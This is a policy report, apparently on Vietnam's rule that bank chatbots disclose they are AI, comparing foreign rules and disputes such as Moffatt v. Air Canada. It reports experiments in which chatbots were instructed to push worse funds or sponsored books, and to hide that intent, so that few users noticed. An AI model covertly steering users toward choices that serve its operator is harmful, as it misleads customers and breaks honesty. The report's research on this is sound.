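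The final value of an investment of *x* units is proportional to (*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee). With 45 units, A is better, because it gives 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 and B gives 39 × 0.97 = 37.83. With 100 units, B is better, because it gives 91.18 and A gives 89.18. The two funds are equal at about 66.7 units. The index doesn't affect which fund is better for a given investment, so choosing the other fund is a mistake.

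Most investors could consult an adviser before choosing. The adviser promoted either the better or the worse fund, at random. Some investors used a chatbot presented neutrally as an AI adviser. Others used the same chatbot presented as their bank's. They were told that the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice, but not which choice would trigger it. Another group chatted with a fellow participant who earned a commission.

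| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral AI adviser | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's AI adviser, with its interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human participant on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without any advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The chatbot was therefore very helpful with good instructions and very harmful with bad ones. Investors knew in both versions that they were dealing with AI, but knowing this did not protect them. Telling them that the bank had an interest made no measurable difference either. The humans steered investors less in both directions. In a smaller test with professional financial advisers, the gap was narrower but remained.

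Every chatbot user received an AI notice, so the experiment doesn't test the notice's effect, but it does show how much harm remains possible after a bank has given one. The small stakes may exaggerate that harm. At the index's expected returns, choosing the wrong fund with the investments in the examples cost about 4 to 6 British pence, so investors had little reason to double-check. A family investing its savings might be more careful. On the other hand, the chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model that newer ones have surpassed.

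The result of disclosing the bank's interest seems to conflict with the British finding that disclosing a chatbot's aim halves its influence. This is probably because the British participants were told more: they learned which position the chatbot would push and how. Investors learned only that the bank stood to gain from one of two choices, not which one, so they could not tell whether to resist the advice or follow it.

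Even a specific warning doesn't always stop a chatbot from swaying people's choices. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and asked 2,012 people to choose a book. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% picked a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% with a chatbot told to promote those books. When the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled each sponsored book "Sponsored", 55.5% still picked one.

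The difference of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant. Given the margins of error, the warning may have had no effect or may have reduced sponsored choices by up to about 12 points. Most of the chatbot's influence on choices remained even with the warning. Taste in books also varies, so someone who picks a sponsored novel and enjoys it has not made a mistake. When the researchers later revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about 5 points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade.

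Participants were poor at spotting the steering. Salvi and colleagues scored how accurately people identified the promoted products, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero. The average was 17.9% without labels and 35.1% with them. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, average accuracy fell to 9.5%. The chatbot sold less when hiding its intent, at 40.7%, but still far more than the search page. All five leading models in the experiment had similar effects.

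None of these experiments tests the error that matters most on a bank's service line, a plainly wrong answer such as a misquoted deposit rate. Researchers could test this by telling half of the customers that they are dealing with AI and counting how many in each half check the rate before depositing money. Without such a test, the claim that a notice makes customers catch more errors is based on common sense.

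### Timing, wording and the offer of a person

Banks have more control over the details of a notice than over whether to give one, but there is little evidence on those details. On timing, the 2019 experiment compared early disclosure with disclosure after the conversation. Vietnamese banks have to decide whether to give the notice in the first sentence or the third, and whether to give it once or repeat it every ten minutes, but the experiment did not test either choice.

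According to Ober, trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a person had reviewed the output. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), which covers news articles, found that the effect varied with the format and detail of the disclosure, and that not every version lowered trust. Readers wanted more transparency, even though it could reduce their trust in the article. A bank might reasonably use a short notice that links to a longer explanation, but nobody seems to have tested that in banking.

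The content of the notice seems to matter more than its tone. The fuller disclosure in the British experiment, like the SBV's fraud warnings, gave people a specific reason to hesitate. "This assistant recommends our own bank's products" might therefore help a customer more than "You are chatting with AI". According to reports, neither the February draft nor Circular 53 requires a statement like the first.

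Adding a person is a different remedy, and it does not always improve decisions. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to examine whether human involvement in AI-based investment advice benefits customers. According to a summary by Greubel and colleagues, a human adviser can make customers more willing to follow the AI's recommendations. This helps when the AI is right, but when it is wrong, a friendly employee who passes on the recommendation may remove doubts that would have stopped the customer from following it.

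### What customers say they want

Survey results are simpler than the experimental findings, as most respondents say they want to know when they are dealing with AI. In Invoca's *AI in Customer Experience* (2026), 83% of US consumers said it matters whether a brand's AI clearly identifies itself, and 57% said it matters a great deal. Aissist, a company that sells AI for customer service, cites a similar figure, 76%, from a 2026 survey by the communications software firm Twilio. Both Invoca and Twilio sell products in this market. Respondents are also inclined to say yes because they give up nothing by asking for honesty.

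In Twilio's survey, 81% of brands reported that their AI identifies itself immediately, but only 22% of consumers agreed. Some companies may be counting a line of small print that customers don't read. Consumers may also have been thinking of other companies or remembering incorrectly, as the British participants did when they recalled a non-existent label. That particular mistake would raise the consumers' figure, though, so it cannot explain why the figure is so low. For an inspector, checking the chat window itself is more reliable than depending on the bank's description or the customer's memory.

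The best survey of bank customers asked about trust more broadly. Commonwealth, a US non-profit, surveyed 3,075 Americans in the summer of 2024 for *Earning Trust with Every Interaction* (2025), with support from a research centre at the bank Capital One. It found that 78% trusted information from their bank's chatbot, while 88% trusted information from an employee. The gap was only ten percentage points, even though most of these chatbots gave prewritten answers and were far weaker than today's.

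Customers complained more about usefulness. While 64% agreed that chatbots could usually help them, 43% found them more frustrating than helpful. When asked what would increase their trust, customers most often chose easy access to a human representative (42%). Trouble reaching one was the second most common reason for losing trust. A notice helps these customers only if they have another way to get help, which Circular 53, as reported, does not guarantee.

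Some customers prefer automated systems to live agents. In interviews, a few people told Commonwealth they worried that a live agent might steal their account details, while an automated system had no reason to. Telling such customers that they are dealing with AI could make them more open. There were too few interviews to show how common this view is.

There appears to be no published survey asking Vietnamese bank customers whether they want to be told when they are dealing with AI, or whether they notice when they are told. The American figures are a weak substitute. Even a good Vietnamese survey would record only what people say they prefer, and it would take an experiment to find out what they do.

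### How far the results apply to Vietnamese banks

The 80% fall in sales is a poor forecast for an ordinary service chatbot. A customer who opens a chat to ask why her card failed has a problem to solve, and she will probably stay if the answers are good. She has also chosen to contact the bank, while the people in the 2019 experiment had not asked for a call. The British result is a better guide for typed chats. Most users will already know they are dealing with AI, so a notice will change little for them, and the bank should lose little by giving one.

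A modern synthetic voice can pass for human, so a notice is most likely to inform people on automated hotlines and outbound calls. Banks also have most reason to fear a notice there. The two field experiments with voice calls took place in Asia, which makes them somewhat more relevant, but neither was in Vietnam. Vietnamese customers have heard many warnings about fraudulent calls, so some might take a notice that the caller is a machine as a sign of a scam. The experiments were not designed to detect that reaction.

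Average effects may hide how much the rule helps the customers who need it most. Participants in online experiments are used to computers, and nearly all of the British ones recognised AI without help, but an elderly customer in a rural province who has just moved from a branch to an app may not. If 98 out of 100 customers already know they are dealing with AI, the average will barely move even when the notice completely changes what the other two understand, so a small average effect is a weak argument against an inexpensive notice.

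The experiments suggest that a bank's instructions to its chatbot matter more than the AI label for customers whom the chatbot might steer towards a bad product. The February draft's ban on exploiting vulnerable customers would address this directly, if Circular 53 keeps it.

Vietnamese banks could produce better evidence themselves. A bank with an older chatbot still in its grace period could introduce the notice for a randomly chosen half of its users a month before the rest. For newer systems, leaving out the notice is no longer lawful, but a bank could compare a bare notice with one that also offers a transfer to an employee. The bank could count how many customers stay in the chat to see whether the notice drives them away. To learn whether it protects them, the bank would have to count how many acted on a wrong answer and how many questioned it first.

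## Notice rules and disputes in other countries

The closest counterpart to Vietnam's notice duty is in the European Union's AI Act, which has required companies to make their chatbots recognisable as AI since 2 August 2026. Regulators in Hong Kong and Singapore have published non-binding expectations for banks, and in India a central bank committee has only made proposals. The best-documented disputes about chatbots concern wrong answers and customers who could not reach an employee, and a notice would have prevented few of them.

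| | Is it binding? | What triggers a notice | Can the customer reach a person? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam: Circular 53 | Yes, since 15 November 2026 | Direct interaction with AI | Review by staff after a complaint about an automated decision | Fines unconfirmed |
| EU: AI Act | Yes, since 2 August 2026 for notices; from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | Direct interaction, unless the AI is obvious | Not under the notice rule; data protection law covers fully automated decisions | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
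| Hong Kong: 2024 circular | No | Generative AI that customers use | Opt-out where practicable in the early stage, otherwise a review | No penalty stated |
| Singapore: 2026 guidelines | No; they start in phases in October 2027 and October 2028 | No fixed trigger in the draft, which scaled transparency to risk | Human oversight in the draft, but no clear right for customers | No fine; MAS may take it into account in supervision |
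| India: 2025 committee report | No | Proposed for customer service and AI-driven credit assessments | Proposed process for contesting AI decisions | None unless the central bank adopts the proposals |

### Which rules are binding

The EU changed its timetable shortly before the notice rule took effect. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists credit scoring among the uses whose deadline moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The transparency duties in Article 50 kept their original date and substance, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin. The law firm COBALT noted that the European Commission has also published guidelines on complying with these duties.

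A European bank must already identify its chatbot as AI, but it has another year to meet the Act's duties for the model that scores loan applications. Vietnam gives banks no such extra time for systems launched since 15 November.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which acts as the territory's central bank, sent a guidance letter on 19 August 2024 to all "authorized institutions", which are banks and other deposit-takers. The letter, *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), calls its contents "guiding principles" and consistently uses "should". The HKMA's register still lists it as current. Circular 53 covers both banks and e-wallet companies, but the HKMA letter does not cover e-wallet companies because they hold a different licence.

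The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026, a day before the first news reports of Circular 53. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reported that they set out supervisory expectations for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* shows that the later date applies to controls over an AI system's life cycle. Baker McKenzie's summary of the November 2025 draft included transparency among those controls. If MAS kept it there in the final version, banks in Singapore have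 until October 2028 to meet the transparency expectations, almost two years after Circular 53 took effect.

MAS originally proposed a single 12-month transition period. In its response to the consultation, the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, an industry body, did not object to that period but asked for more time or a phased start for complex areas (ASIFMA, 2026). The final timetable resembles that request, though other respondents may have made it too.

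India is at an earlier stage. In August 2025, its central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), published a committee's report on AI in finance with 26 recommendations, according to the RBI's press release. The legal publisher Chambers reported that an annex suggests adding AI provisions to seven existing sets of rules, including those on customer service and digital lending. Humaineeti, a small website on AI policy, described the recommendations as not yet binding and mentioned a government review of AI risks in finance in April 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the RBI has since adopted any of the recommendations.

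VIFC Insight wrote in June that Vietnam's binding rules set the country apart from regional peers that had acted earlier, naming Singapore and Hong Kong. This contrast holds for both places, even after Singapore's final guidelines, and for India's proposals too, but not for Asia as a whole. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance when a product or service runs on generative AI. Like Vietnam's AI Law, it is a general statute. Vietnam may still be unusual in having a binding AI regulation written specifically for banks, but confirming that would require a survey of more countries.

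The difference between law and guidance is also smaller in banking than in most industries, because a bank that ignored a letter from its licensing authority would have to explain itself at the next inspection. Customers still gain more from a binding rule, because they can point to a duty that the bank owed, while guidance is mainly useful to the supervisor.

### What triggers a notice

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that they are informed they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, given the circumstances. No such exception appears in accounts of Circular 53.

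A European bank could argue that its typed chat window needs no notice in 2026 because customers can already tell they are using a chatbot. The British experiment, in which nearly everyone recognised the chatbot without a label, supports that argument. But the legal test is based on an observant user, so it gives little protection to customers who would miss the signs. A bank would also find it hard to use the exception for a hotline with a natural synthetic voice.

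The Act is clearer about timing than the reported Vietnamese rules. People must receive the information in a clear and distinguishable way no later than their first interaction with the system, so a clause in an account contract would be a poor way to comply.

According to the law firm Reed Smith, Article 50 also covers synthetic content, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and deepfakes. The SBV's February draft dealt with much the same subjects, which suggests that the drafters had studied the EU's text, though similar concerns could have produced similar rules. The EU made allowances for existing material that the Vietnamese accounts do not mention. Companies need not label AI-generated content from before 2 August 2026, and those with AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks.

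Hong Kong's letter applies to fewer systems but calls for a fuller notice. It covers generative AI in customer-facing services, while principles from 2019 cover other uses of AI. Banks should disclose that they use generative AI, what they use it for and its limitations. A notice that followed this guidance might read: "This assistant uses generative AI to answer questions about deposits. It can misstate interest rates, so check the rate table before you open an account." Under Circular 53, as reported, "You are chatting with AI" would be enough. Experiments suggest that telling customers what to check is more useful than the label alone, although nobody seems to have tested the wording of the longer notice.

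Under Singapore's draft, banks would decide how much transparency an AI system needed by assessing its risk. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reported that higher standards would apply where AI decisions had significant effects on customers. A scoring system that refuses loans would therefore need more transparency than a chatbot that gives opening hours. Vietnam's notice duty, by contrast, clearly covers the chatbot but probably not the scoring system.

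Flexibility makes it hard for a bank to tell whether it has done enough. ASIFMA asked MAS to clarify what a bank had to tell customers, whether that included the model's features or the data, and what kind of channel for redress would be appropriate. Banks in Vietnam have similar questions about explanations, but they know that a chatbot must identify itself.

The EU's rule and India's proposal would do more for the borrower who never sees the AI. The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. From December 2027 at the earliest, a lender that uses such a system to make a decision, or to help make one, will have to tell the applicant. In India, the committee suggested requiring disclosure of AI-driven credit assessments in digital lending, according to a summary on the legal website Mondaq. Under either rule,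 the shop owner in Đà Nẵng would know that AI had scored her application.

### Whether the customer can reach a person

Hong Kong's letter goes furthest on this question. In the early stage of a service, banks should let customers opt out of generative AI and request human intervention in its decisions "at their discretion as far as practicable". Customers do not need to complain or give a reason. If a bank cannot offer an opt-out, it should let customers request a review of the AI's decisions. As far as press accounts show, customers in Vietnam can get only a review, and they must complain to get it.

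The wording gives Hong Kong's banks considerable discretion. The HKMA did not define the early stage, so a bank that launched its chatbot in 2024 could argue that this stage is over. Banks may also replace the opt-out with other measures that have the same effect. A bank with few call-centre staff may conclude that an opt-out is not practicable.

Europeans' right to speak to a person comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, rather than from Article 50. The GDPR entitles people to human intervention when a company makes a decision about them solely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, as a loan refusal normally does. As with Circular 53, a lender might avoid the rule by having a person nominally approve the decision.

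The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan, even if a person formally signed off at the end. The ruling has no force in Vietnam, but it offers the SBV a workable test based on how much the score influenced the outcome.

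In Singapore's draft, human oversight was a control that the bank applied to its AI. An employee can provide this oversight by watching a system's error rate, without speaking to any customer. India's committee proposed a process for customers to contest AI-driven decisions, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2025). That process would be closer to Vietnam's complaints rule than Singapore's approach is.

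### Penalties and enforcement

The EU has the clearest penalty. A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. An authority would be very unlikely to impose that for one missing line of text, since it must consider how serious the breach was and how many people it affected.

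The Hong Kong letter sets no penalty. In Singapore, breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS may take a breach into account when assessing an institution's risk. A poor assessment can lead to closer supervision, which costs a bank money even without a fine. Vietnam has a binding duty but no confirmed fine for breaching it, so the consequences for a Vietnamese bank may be milder in practice than "binding" implies.

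It is too early to judge enforcement of the EU's notice rule. The Act's supervision and enforcement provisions took effect on 2 August 2026, as the lawyers Massa, Grech and Scicluna noted, and four months is a short time for an authority to investigate a complaint, hear the company and decide on a fine. It is unconfirmed whether any authority elsewhere penalised a company in 2025 or 2026 for failing to disclose a chatbot. The available disputes therefore come from other areas of law and show only indirectly how much a notice matters.

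### A chatbot's wrong answer: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In the best-known dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's mistake.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on the airline's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied within the 90 days and sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used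 "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the website against another.

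Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The decision seems to contain two addition errors. The tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, a total of C$1,640.36, but the tribunal used C$1,630.36. It also overstated the reduced price of the first flight by C$10. Based on the tribunal's own figures, the damages should have been C$670.88.

A notice would have changed little. Both sides implicitly accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee. Moffatt recognised the chatbot and still believed its answer, which the tribunal found reasonable. Phoning the airline that same day did not help either. Moffatt learned the approximate reduced fare, but there was no evidence that the employee had mentioned the rule on late applications.

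The case did not settle whether a stronger warning would have protected the airline. If the chat window had displayed "Answers may be wrong; check our fare rules", Air Canada could have argued that relying on the answer was unreasonable. Disclosing limitations, as the HKMA recommends, might therefore help customers and also help banks defend themselves in court. The effect would depend largely on how prominent and specific the warning was. A court might give little weight to a general warning if the company invited customers to use the chatbot for exactly the question it got wrong.

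Circular 53's liability rule covers decisions and may not cover answers, so a Vietnamese customer whose bank's chatbot misquoted a deposit rate might have to rely on general civil law, as Moffatt relied on the law of negligence. Her compensation could also be smaller than she expects. The tribunal in Moffatt's case aimed to put the customer in the position they would have been in without the wrong statement. If a chatbot promises 7% on a one-year deposit of VND100 million that really pays 5%, and she could have earned 5.5% at another bank, her loss under that approach is the VND500,000 she would have earned by switching banks, rather than the VND2 million difference between the promised and actual interest.

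The decision is a weak precedent and does not bind courts, even in Canada. Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar disputes. Air Canada also defended itself badly. It relied on its contract terms without submitting them and did not explain why it should not be liable for its chatbot. A better-prepared company might have made the case closer.

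The airline's chatbot also used older technology. The chat took place less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot probably gave prewritten answers that the airline could have checked in advance. A bank cannot check every sentence a generative model might produce. A court would have to decide what reasonable care means for such a system, perhaps by looking at how the bank tested it and whether it corrected known mistakes.

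The case is well known partly because it is unusual. Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued a C$880 claim for 15 months. Most customers with a similar loss would probably give up or accept a voucher, like the C$200 coupon Air Canada offered, and those disputes end without a public decision.

### Complaints about bank chatbots in the United States

Regulators see more of these smaller problems. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal agency, reviewed the banking market and complaints from the public. Its report, *Chatbots in consumer finance*, found that the ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots, and that an estimated 98 million people, about 37% of the population, had dealt with one in 2022. The report cited savings of roughly $0.70 for each conversation that a chatbot handled instead of an employee, which gives banks a reason to keep customers in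 the chat.

Many of the complaints described what the CFPB called "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach an employee. One customer tried to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due, got stuck in a loop with the virtual assistant and expected a late fee. Another wanted to contest a debt, but the chat kept asking for a login to an account that the person did not have. Both knew they were dealing with a machine and needed an employee, so telling them again that the assistant was AI would only have irritated them more.

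In one complaint, though, a notice might have helped. A customer reported an incorrect transaction through a bank's chat service and was promised a credit within 48 hours. The credit never came, and a second "agent" said the first had not opened a dispute. The complaint does not make clear whether these agents were people or software. A customer who knew which they were might have judged the promise differently, or asked for a case number at once.

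Complaints cannot show how common such failures are. If only one in 10,000 of the 98 million users had complained, the CFPB would still have had 9,800 complaints to quote from. The report also cited a survey in which 80% of people who had used a chatbot felt more frustrated afterwards. The share was much lower in Commonwealth's later survey, but the questions differed, so the gap does not show that chatbots improved.

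The CFPB's criticism of the technology is now more outdated than its criticism of the banks. In 2023 many chatbots recognised only certain words or followed a fixed menu, and current models can handle far more. But even with a better model, customers cannot reach an employee if the bank has decided not to offer that option.

The CFPB warned that a chatbot might not recognise a customer's dispute, so the bank would never start its formal process. Under Circular 53, Vietnamese customers get a human review by complaining, and many will first complain in the chat window. If the chatbot treats "this refusal is wrong" as a question about loan conditions, no employee will see the complaint. A bank could prevent this by adding a button that sends the conversation to the complaints team.
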